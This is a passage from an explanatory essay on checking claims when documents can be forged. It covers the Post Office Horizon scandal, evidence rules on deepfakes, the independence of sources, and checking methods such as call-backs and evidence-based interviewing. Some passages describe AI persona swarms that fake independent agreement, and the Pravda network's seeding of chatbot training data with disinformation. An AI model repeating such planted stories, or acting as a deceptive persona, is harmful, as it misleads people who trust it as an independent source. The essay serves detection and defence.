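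Even a finished wallet would do little to authenticate hotel receipts. It could prove who Martin is and perhaps that he holds a driving license, but it couldn't show where he slept unless hotels started issuing credentials for stays.

### Genuine records that are wrong

An authenticated record proves what its issuer recorded, but the issuer can be mistaken. Horizon, the accounting software Fujitsu built for British Post Office branches, is a well-known example. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

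Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. At a Scottish branch in 2015, a screen failed to close properly and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 delivery of cash four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Nobody had forged the entries. A digital signature on them would have proved only that they came from Horizon, not that they were correct.

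The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £25,000 recorded by Horizon, its accounting system. He had no lawyer. In January 2007, the judge concluded that Horizon was working properly and ruled against him, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. English courts at the time presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, and the people best placed to produce it worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office. In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Courts and Parliament have since overturned hundreds of subpostmasters' convictions.

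The Post Office issued the records and also used them to accuse people. Its figures were therefore evidence offered by one side of the dispute, though they looked like an independent institution's record. An authenticated record deserves more weight when the issuer has no stake in the dispute, as a phone company usually has none in a couple's quarrel.

Issuers can also lose control of their signatures. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to impersonate Google and spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers then stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones that the Dutch government's websites depended on.

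A dishonest employee can falsify an issuer's records without breaking into its systems. The German payments company Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in two banks in the Philippines and gave its auditor documents to prove it. In June 2020, both banks said the documents were false and Wirecard wasn't a customer. One of them, BDO, said one of its junior officers appeared to have falsified a certificate. An auditor who telephoned that officer would have heard that the money was there, so it matters whom an auditor asks at the issuer.

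People can also obtain genuine records by fraud. In 2023, a British court jailed three men who had supplied real passports to criminals. The gang paid people who had little use for a passport, then applied to renew those people's old passports with photographs of the criminals. The passport office itself issued the documents, so they would pass any test of their origin.

Martin could do something similar by paying for a refundable room, keeping the invoice and canceling. If Ines asks the hotel whether the invoice is genuine, the hotel will say yes, so she has to ask whether he kept the booking. The hotel's records might also show that the electronic key opened the door at ten that night, but not who slept in the room. No institution records what a manager approved in a corridor.

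### People with no record to fetch

As authenticated records become more common, people who can't supply them will find it harder to be believed. Britain's Windrush scandal shows what can happen to people without documents. Many people who had come legally from the Caribbean before 1973 never received papers confirming their right to stay. When the government tightened its checks on immigrants in the 2010s, officials asked these arrivals for documents covering decades of residence. The Home Office had destroyed an archive of landing cards that recorded some of their arrivals. People who had lived in Britain since childhood lost jobs, homes and medical care, and the government detained or deported some of them.

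Getting a digital credential usually requires earlier documents, so people who have none are left out. Finland will give its new digital identity certificate to people who already have a valid passport or identity card, according to Biometric Update's *Finland, Bulgaria establish oversight for EUDI Wallet, but differ in practical readiness*. EU law says that people who choose not to use a wallet must not be disadvantaged, as Legal 500 notes. That protects them only if banks and offices keep offering another way to prove identity, and Martin would naturally choose the way with the weaker checks.

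Authenticated records can also reveal too much. To check one salary, the lender in the example sees six months of Martin's spending, which may include payments to a clinic or a trade union. A credential that proved only that he earns over £3,000 would reveal less. But if Nadia shows the same signed list of hashes to two shops, they can compare their logs and tell that the same person visited both, even if neither knows her name. Wallets can reduce this risk by using a fresh copy of the credential each time. Digital rights groups warn that the European safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

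### What courts accept

American federal courts don't require an authenticated record before a jury may see a document. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering an exhibit needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is what the party claims. Kelly Griffith, a legal editor at Thomson Reuters, calls this a fairly low bar. For example, a party can introduce a voice recording through a witness who knows the speaker's voice. If Martin sued his company over the £140, his own testimony that the hotel had given him the receipt would probably be enough. The company could dispute it, and the jury would decide whether to believe him.

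Rule 902 lets some records in without a live witness. Since 2017, it has covered records that an electronic system generates, such as a hotel's log of door keys, if a qualified person certifies in writing how the system works. A hotel's technician could certify the log. The rule also covers data copied from a device, where an expert typically certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. In both cases, the other side must get notice and a chance to object. The certificate settles where the record came from but doesn't establish that the record is accurate, so a printout from software like Horizon could meet the rule and still be wrong.

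Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, which governs criminal trials and other federal matters, sets a similarly low bar. Whoever offers an electronic document must produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that the document is what it appears to be. Canadian law also requires proof that the system that stored the document was reliable, but section 31.3 lets courts presume this if the opposing party stored the document, or if an outsider not controlled by the party offering it stored it in the ordinary course of business. These presumptions favor records that the person making the claim didn't control, and that lack of control is also the reason for trusting found evidence. Courts can also presume reliability from evidence that the computer was working properly, but that presumption could fail in a case like Castleton's.

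### Should American courts demand more?

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted two rules in response to AI, one of which, Rule 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. A party who claims that AI fabricated an exhibit would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the exhibit would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouches for a recording would not usually be enough to meet that standard, because a convincing fake could have fooled the witness too.

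The requirement to produce evidence first is meant to limit the liar's dividend. A litigant couldn't make the other side prove every video genuine just by saying "deepfake". The committee thinks existing rules already prevent vaguer attacks, and mentions a case where a court didn't let the defense demonstrate how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

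The other draft, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. If a litigant ran an exhibit through a detection program and offered the result without an expert to explain it, the result would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert.

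Neither draft is in force or close to taking effect. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for another round of comment and to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve. It heard from experts on October 15. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panelists struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, that representatives of OpenAI and Meta described the difficulty of authenticating audio and video, and that the committee appeared split. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

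The main argument for waiting to change the rules is that judges rarely encounter deepfake challenges. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) said they had dealt with one. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* adds that most would already reject a challenge made without evidence. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues that the existing principles still work and judges need training in what AI can do. Judges can also use the current rules to hold a hearing well before trial and exclude a doubtful exhibit if its likely prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, as *Deepfakes in Court*, an essay on national security cases, recommends.

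Rule 707 has also drawn objections. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an association of trial lawyers feared the first version would make it harder to use ordinary surveillance footage and location data, while others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. The Department of Justice thought the rule addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union disagreed and told the committee that criminal courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony.

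The legal scholar Maura Grossman, who proposed a deepfake rule with the former judge Paul Grimm, says in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that fabricated images and sound can strongly affect perception and memory, so judges need a way to keep them from the jury. Three scholars at Florida State University argue, in a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), that the current rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognize when they can't. The experiments on photographs and receipts give good reason to doubt that assumption. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) warns that judges may differ on whether to admit similar disputed evidence, depending on how comfortable they are with the technology.

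The survey counts only challenges, so it misses any forgery that nobody suspects. Rule 901(c) wouldn't catch such a forgery either, because the judge would look into an exhibit only after the other side had produced evidence against it. The rule would mainly help litigants who have some evidence of fabrication but not enough to persuade a jury. The phone company's records would have helped Melissa Sims, the Florida woman jailed over text messages she says she never sent, more than a new standard of proof.

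One judge who answered the survey described a case that went wrong well before the trial stage. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to a federal indictment in Texas. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The docket contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic, so a stricter rule for admitting evidence at trial might never have applied.

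## Does checking one source against another still work?

Comparing the screenshots in Melissa Sims's case with the phone company's records was a way of checking one source against another. Such checks work only if the sources are independent, so that one person's lie can't shape them all. AI has made it easier to fabricate sources that appear independent.

### What a second document adds

In the earlier example with invented numbers, nine in ten hotel claims are true. An honest traveler has a receipt 95% of the time and a dishonest one produces a forgery 60% of the time, so a receipt has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Suppose Ines also asks for the booking email, which honest travelers can find 95% of the time.

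If a dishonest traveler needed a different forger for each document, and each forger independently succeeded 60% of the time, he would have both documents 36% of the time. An honest traveler has both about 90% of the time, so the ratio for the pair is 2.5. But someone who has just made a receipt with AI can make a matching email a minute later. If every traveler who forges one document forges both, dishonest travelers have the pair 60% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. That is slightly lower than the ratio for the receipt alone, because honest travelers who have the receipt have sometimes lost the email, while every forger with a receipt also has the email.

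Asking for more paperwork makes this worse. An honest traveler who keeps each document 95% of the time has all ten only 60% of the time. Forgers have complete sets at the same rate, so a complete set doesn't help Ines tell the two apart.

| What Ines has | Likelihood ratio | Share of such claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| One receipt | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| Two documents, forged separately if false | 2.5 | 4.2% |
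| Two documents, from one forger if false | 1.5 | 6.9% |
| Ten documents, from one forger if false | 1.0 | 10% |
| Confirmation from an outside source | 45 | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that Ines consults a source Martin can't reach, such as the hotel's own records, and that it confirms 90% of true claims and 2% of false ones. Confirmation is therefore 45 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. Martin would need more than eight separately forged documents to match that ratio.

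The outside source is less useful when it fails to confirm a claim. Out of 1,000 claims, it would leave 98 of the 100 false ones unconfirmed, but also 90 of the 900 true ones. A true claim might go unconfirmed because a clerk misspelled a name or the company made the booking. Ines should treat a failed check as a reason to ask more questions.

The ratio of 45 also holds only if Martin can't influence the source. If he and other liars could get 20% of false claims confirmed, for instance by printing a friend's phone number on the receipt, the ratio would fall to 4.5.

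### When agreement is evidence

*Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003), examines when a story deserves more belief because its parts fit together. In their example, three sources describe a murder. One says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that means little if the three sources agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. In this account, sources are independent if each observes the fact they report and neither the other reports nor the other facts influence them.

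The sources must also be partly reliable. If they always told the truth, Ines could believe them whether or not their statements fitted together, and if they answered by tossing coins, any agreement would be luck. For sources in between, Bovens and Hartmann derive the probability that every statement is true once all the reports have come in:

probability = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here a₀ is the probability, before any reports, that all the statements are true, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. The ratio x is the probability that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it reports the statement if it is true. This is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio.

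Suppose three people each make a statement about Martin's trip, and each is half as likely to make their statement if it is false as if it is true (x is one half). Ines initially sees a 5% chance that all three statements are true. If the statements fit together so tightly that all are true or all are false, the reports raise that chance to 30%. If they fit badly, so that exactly one is false whenever they aren't all true, the chance rises only to about 10%. Coherence matters a lot in this example. But if the three people agreed on the tightly fitting story beforehand, their reports count as one, and the chance rises only to about 10%.

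Agreement between reports also adds no support for a claim if each report has no evidential value on its own. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) discusses proofs that coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim under certain conditions. In a simple case, independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1. Their ratios multiply to 1, so together they leave the claim's probability unchanged.

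### Sources that share a weakness

Two reports from the same person can both be wrong for the same reason. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), a source is either completely reliable or a randomizer, which says yes with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. The person asking doesn't know which kind of source it is, but learns something about this from the answers.

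When a source may say yes to anything, a second yes from that source can make a claim less believable. For example, Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that Martin stayed at the hotel, and she asks Tom, a colleague who was there. Tom is equally likely to be careful or to say yes to any question 90% of the time. She asks whether he saw Martin in the bar, which would have happened 40% of the time if Martin stayed and 10% if he didn't. Tom says yes, and the chance that Martin stayed rises to 57%. She then asks whether he saw Martin at breakfast, which had the same chances of happening. Tom says yes again, and the chance that Martin stayed falls to 54%, because two unlikely sightings suggest that Tom says yes to almost anything. If a different colleague, just as likely to be careful, had said yes to the second question instead, the chance would have risen to 63%.

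In one example from Bovens and Hartmann's model, two reports of the same fact from one source raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while reports from two independent sources raise it only to 77%. Unreliable sources here say yes 20% of the time, so a source that says yes twice is probably reliable.

A forger, however, doesn't answer at random. All of Martin's documents support his claim, so a biased source is the better model for someone facing a possible forger. If the unreliable sources in the example always said yes, two reports from one source would raise the probability only to 54%, while one report from each of two independent sources would raise it to 59%, so independence is better again. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, reached the same general conclusion by treating unreliable sources as systematically biased. Osimani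 and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, also found that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability.

### How AI fakes independence

Forgers used to find it hard to keep a large set of documents consistent. The reviewers in the loan experiment detected altered files only through mismatched numbers. Software that fills in every document from one list of names, dates and amounts would prevent those mismatches, so the documents would seem to confirm each other.

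One forged document can also reach people by several routes. According to Platformer, the food-delivery hoaxer said he had given his invented Uber paper to other reporters. If several of them had published it, readers would have seen the same claim from several news organizations, all relying on one file.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes a larger version of the problem. A swarm is a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal across several platforms with little human supervision. The agents vary their wording and adapt to people's reactions. One operator could run thousands of these personas. Readers would see what looked like many people from different communities reaching the same opinion, and might give that agreement as much weight as independent judgments.

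Repetition often exposed older campaigns. Platforms look for accounts that act too similarly to be independent, such as hundreds posting the same sentence at the same time. AI personas can each use different slang, photographs and posting times, so Schroeder and colleagues propose searching for subtler signs of coordination. But real protesters also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, and operators can train their personas to imitate those protesters.

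The article mostly describes what swarms could do, and it presents the harms to democracy as dependent on how platforms respond. As a reason for caution about the effects, it cites the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign relied on human workers, and AI could make such campaigns cheaper and faster, but even a large number of fake accounts can influence people only if people see their posts.

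Fake websites can affect people who never visit them. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human readers, so Schroeder and colleagues suspect that their operators mainly want AI developers to collect the articles as training data. Someone who then checks a claim with a chatbot may get the network's version back as if it came from an independent source.

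Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots did so about a third of the time. Later that year, a study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in about 8%, mainly on topics that better sources hardly covered. The two studies asked the chatbots different questions, and NewsGuard sells services against misinformation. If the lack of better sources is the cause, as Alyukov's study suggests, the risk is greatest for obscure claims, which are also the hardest to check elsewhere.

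### Witnesses who have seen the fake

A forger can also damage a source he doesn't control by changing what a real witness remembers. The psychologists Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade tested this in *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2009). They falsely accused people of cheating in a computerized gambling task, then told some that a video showed them cheating and showed others a doctored video. Those who saw the video were more likely to confess without resisting and to come to believe they had cheated.

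Wade, Nash and Sarah Green then tested whether a doctored video could lead people to give false eyewitness statements. Participants in their 2010 study did a gambling task beside another person, who didn't cheat. The researchers later asked them to sign a statement that they had seen the other person cheat, and told them to sign only if they were certain. Nearly half of those who had watched a doctored video eventually signed, compared with about 10% of those who were only told that a video existed and about 5% of those who heard only the accusation.

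AI can now produce such material without a skilled video editor. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a series of photographs, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed them the same photographs or altered versions. People who saw AI-made videos of AI-edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again. They were also somewhat more confident in those memories.

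Signing a statement in a laboratory has few consequences for a participant, and the photographs in the 2025 study were mostly not of the participants' own lives. People may more strongly resist false memories of something important. But the experiments show that a witness who agrees with a recording may have learned the story from it. If Martin shows Tom a fabricated photograph of the two of them at breakfast and Tom then "remembers" the meal, Ines still has only one source. She can reduce this risk by asking Tom what he remembers before he sees the photograph, and by questioning witnesses separately.

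### Leaving the page

When professional fact-checkers reach an unfamiliar website, they often leave it almost at once and search for what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call this lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they compared ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students. One task involved the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has more than 60,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's page more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students. The others had spent longer reading the pages, and the College controlled everything they saw on its own.

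People can learn to check one source against another. In a 2022 field study with 499 participants, Wineburg and colleagues taught this skill in six lessons to students in high-school government classes. These students improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual lessons.

Searching online can also mislead people. In experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), searching online before judging recent news articles made people about 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Some of them had searched for the article's headline or unusual phrases from it, which led them to pages that repeated the story.

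A network of fake sites exploits this weakness. Suppose a fraudster invents a supplier and gives it a website, customer reviews and two articles in an invented trade magazine. A search for the supplier's name will bring up mostly pages he made. Ines should look instead for sources that predate the fraud, such as the official company register or a customer she already knows. She should also check whether the articles have separate origins, because ten pages that repeat one press release count as one source.

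### Finding the place

Open-source investigators compare photographs and videos with public information such as maps, satellite images and weather records. Part of this work is geolocation, which means establishing where a picture was taken.

In July 2018, a video appeared online of soldiers leading two women and two young children along a dirt road and shooting them. Cameroon's government called it fake news. Africa Eye, a BBC investigations team, matched the outline of the mountains in the video to a ridge in the far north of Cameroon, and the buildings and trees to satellite images. The team narrowed down the date using buildings that appeared in only some of the satellite images and a path visible only in the dry season. The soldiers' shadows gave the angle of the sun, which placed the killings between March 20 and April 5, 2015. The government later arrested seven soldiers, and in 2020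 a military court sentenced four of them to ten years in prison.

The method can expose forgeries as well as confirm genuine recordings. An image generator may draw a believable ridge that doesn't exist anywhere. A forger can avoid this by changing only the people in a real photograph of the right place, because the mountains will still match. A match therefore supports the location without proving that the event happened there. Investigators can ask for other people's recordings of the event, which a forger would have to fabricate from every angle.

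This takes skill and often weeks of work, so it is better suited to investigating war crimes than to checking hotel claims. It also needs a visible landscape, which Martin's receipt doesn't have, and a photograph of a hotel bathroom could come from almost any city.

### Calling back

The employee at Arup checked with head office only after he had sent the money. In a call-back, the person who gets a request checks before acting on it. They end the conversation, find a number in a source the caller did not supply, and call it. This would defeat even a perfect voice clone, because the new call goes to the real person's phone.

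Criminals have found ways around checking one source against another. In Britain, fraudsters telephoned people on landlines, claimed to be from the bank, and told them to hang up and call the number on their bank card. The fraudster stayed on the line and played a recorded dial tone. Because a landline call ended only when the caller hung up, victims who dialled the bank were still connected to the fraudster. Phone companies later shortened the time a line stayed open after the person called had hung up. A criminal may also take over the real person's phone number or email account, so it is worth checking a large payment through more than one channel.

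Asking a caller something only the real person would know can sometimes replace calling that person to check. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages and then a phone call from someone imitating the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The answer had never been public, so the caller couldn't have learned it from recordings of Vigna's speeches. But the method fails if the impostor has read the two men's messages.

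Evidence for call-backs comes mainly from cases like these, which don't show how often employees make the call. Many fraudsters discourage the call by demanding speed or secrecy, as they did at Arup by asking for "confidential transactions". A company can counter this with a rule that nobody may skip the call, however senior the requester seems.

### Interviewing with evidence in hand

An interviewer who already has reliable outside evidence about an event can make better use of it by keeping it secret at first. This interview method is called strategic use of evidence. Ines knows that the customer moved the Leeds meeting to a video call and that Martin joined the next morning's call from his kitchen, so she could use the method in four steps.

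1. She asks Martin to describe the trip in his own words and doesn't mention the calls.
2. She asks about details that the evidence bears on, such as where he was at nine the next morning. His answer may rule out excuses he could otherwise invent later.
3. She reveals what she knows gradually, perhaps saying first that somebody spoke to him that morning, and only later that they saw his kitchen.
4. She compares his answers with the evidence at each stage.

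Guilty people who don't know what evidence the interviewer has tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts, and so contradict the evidence. Innocent people usually have less to hide and volunteer more. *Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that showing guilty people the evidence at the start lets them make up a story that fits it.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the method with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the method correctly judged whether the suspect was lying 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the others. Liars also contradicted the evidence more when their interviewer had learned the method.

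Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, list two overall estimates of the method's effect, 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen liar would contradict the evidence more than a randomly chosen honest person about 77% of the time under the smaller estimate and 89% under the larger. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) confirms that both late and gradual disclosure draw more contradictions from guilty suspects than early disclosure, but it also reports signs that small studies may have exaggerated some effects. Innocent people contradict the evidence too, because they forget and make mistakes, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further.

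The method keeps its main advantage even when documents can be forged, because Martin can't make his receipt agree with a call log he doesn't know about. He could use an AI model to list records that might exist, but not to find out which ones Ines had. A detailed forgery may even help her, because it commits him to a check-out time before the interview begins. But the surprise works only once. If she shows him the log and adjourns for a week, he can return with a forged train ticket showing that he left Leeds at five in the morning. She should get his full account before she reveals anything, and check later documents separately.

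The method fails when the interviewer's own evidence is forged. If police had questioned Sims this way about the text messages, her truthful denial would have contradicted the evidence, just as a guilty person's lie would. An interviewer who believed the screenshots would have become more confident that she was lying. The doctored-video experiments suggest that some innocent people would also start to doubt their own memories. Investigators therefore need to authenticate their evidence before using it this way, particularly if it came from someone with an interest in the case.

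### Asking for details to check

The verifiability approach is based on a dilemma for liars, whose stories seem more honest with more details, but an investigator might check those details. Liars can avoid this risk by giving details that nobody can check. *Verbal Lie Detection* counts an activity as checkable if the speaker did it with a named person, a named person witnessed it, a camera recorded it, or it left a trace such as a phone call or a receipt. An investigator might be able to check "I was on the number 25 bus" against a recording, but "I was alone in my kitchen" is hard to check.

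Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021), in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, combined 28 comparisons and found that honest people gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations. At that difference, an honest person would give more such details than a liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They found no good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details. *The verifiability approach* (2021), a separate analysis covering 1,532 people, put the difference in checkable details at 0.42. The difference was larger when interviewers asked for details they could check, probably because honest people could add more of them.

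Ines can't turn these averages into a rule for judging a single claim, because nobody knows how few checkable details should arouse suspicion. Brennen and Magnussen also note that many of the studies were small, and that researchers who invented the approach helped write many of those with the largest effects. Verschuere and colleagues found a larger difference for alibis, but a smaller one when participants had an incentive to seem credible. That is a concern for expense claims, because every claimant has that incentive.

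Forgery weakens the verifiability approach more than it weakens strategic use of evidence. Liars avoid checkable details because they fear that someone will check them. But if Martin expects Ines to look only at what he attaches, he can mention a taxi, a restaurant and a colleague, then supply forged receipts for the first two and a fake message from the colleague. A count of checkable details, which Levine regards as only a cue, would then make him look honest.

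His advice to check verifiable details when people provide them still works if the check doesn't rely on sources the claimant supplies. The taxi company has its own booking record, and Ines can call the colleague on the number in the staff directory.

### What checking costs

Most of these methods take longer than making a forgery. A call-back takes minutes, a trained interview perhaps an hour plus preparation, and geolocation days or weeks. Brennen and Magnussen think strategic use of evidence suits investigations of a few suspects but not screening airline passengers. A fraudster can submit a hundred small claims in an afternoon, each for less money than it would cost to check.

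Access to a second source is often a harder limit. Ines can ask a colleague about Martin, but she has no right to his phone's location data. A hotel may refuse to discuss a guest. Police can use legal authority to demand records, but they have to think of asking. Someone who knows these limits can choose a lie that only private records would expose.

Geolocation, lateral reading and interviews don't help a listener who never becomes suspicious, because they begin only when somebody decides that a claim needs checking, and a good forgery can prevent that. Routine checks don't depend on suspicion. Suppose Ines checked one claim in ten, chosen at random, against a source that fails to confirm 98% of false claims. Each false claim would have about a 10% chance of failing a check, but if Martin made 20 over a year, the chance that at least one would fail is about 87%. She would make about a tenth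 as many calls as if she checked everything, and neither his manner nor the quality of his forgeries would affect which claims she picked.
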